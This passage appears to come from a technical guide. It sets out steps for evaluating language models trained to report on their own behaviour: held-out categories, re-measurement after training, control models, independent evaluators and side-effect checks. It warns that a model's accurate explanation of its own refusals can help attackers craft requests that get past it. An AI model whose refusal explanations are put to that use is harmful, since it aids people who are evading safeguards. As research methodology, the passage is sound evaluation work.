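Engineers should save the original model and set their pass marks before training. They can then test the result as follows:

1. **Hold out whole kinds of fact.** New examples of a familiar kind are too easy. If training used random words, the test should include hints about opinions. If it used implanted habits, the test should include kinds of habit that the training left out. Each kind needs its own score, because an average could hide a complete failure like those of the introspection adapter.
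2. **Measure the behaviour again after training.** Score the reports against both the old and the new behaviour. If they match the old behaviour better, the self-model is out of date. If they match the new behaviour only because it has moved towards the labels, the training has changed the model's habits. Engineers who retrain should repeat the measurement each round and check that the error is shrinking.
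3. **Include models with nothing to report.** Fine-tune some copies on ordinary data and ask them the same questions to measure false alarms.
4. **Use an independent evaluator.** For an autoencoder, this means a reconstructor that has never seen the verbaliser's output, together with a test of individual claims. To test for privileged access, train another model on the same labels, as Li and colleagues did.
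5. **Check for side effects.** Compare accuracy, refusals and the length of explanations before and after training. The models that Cheah and colleagues trained wrote shorter explanations, which may leave out context that a reader needs. Accurate reports can also help attackers. As *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* warns, a model that explains why it refused a harmful request may help somebody write one that it will accept.
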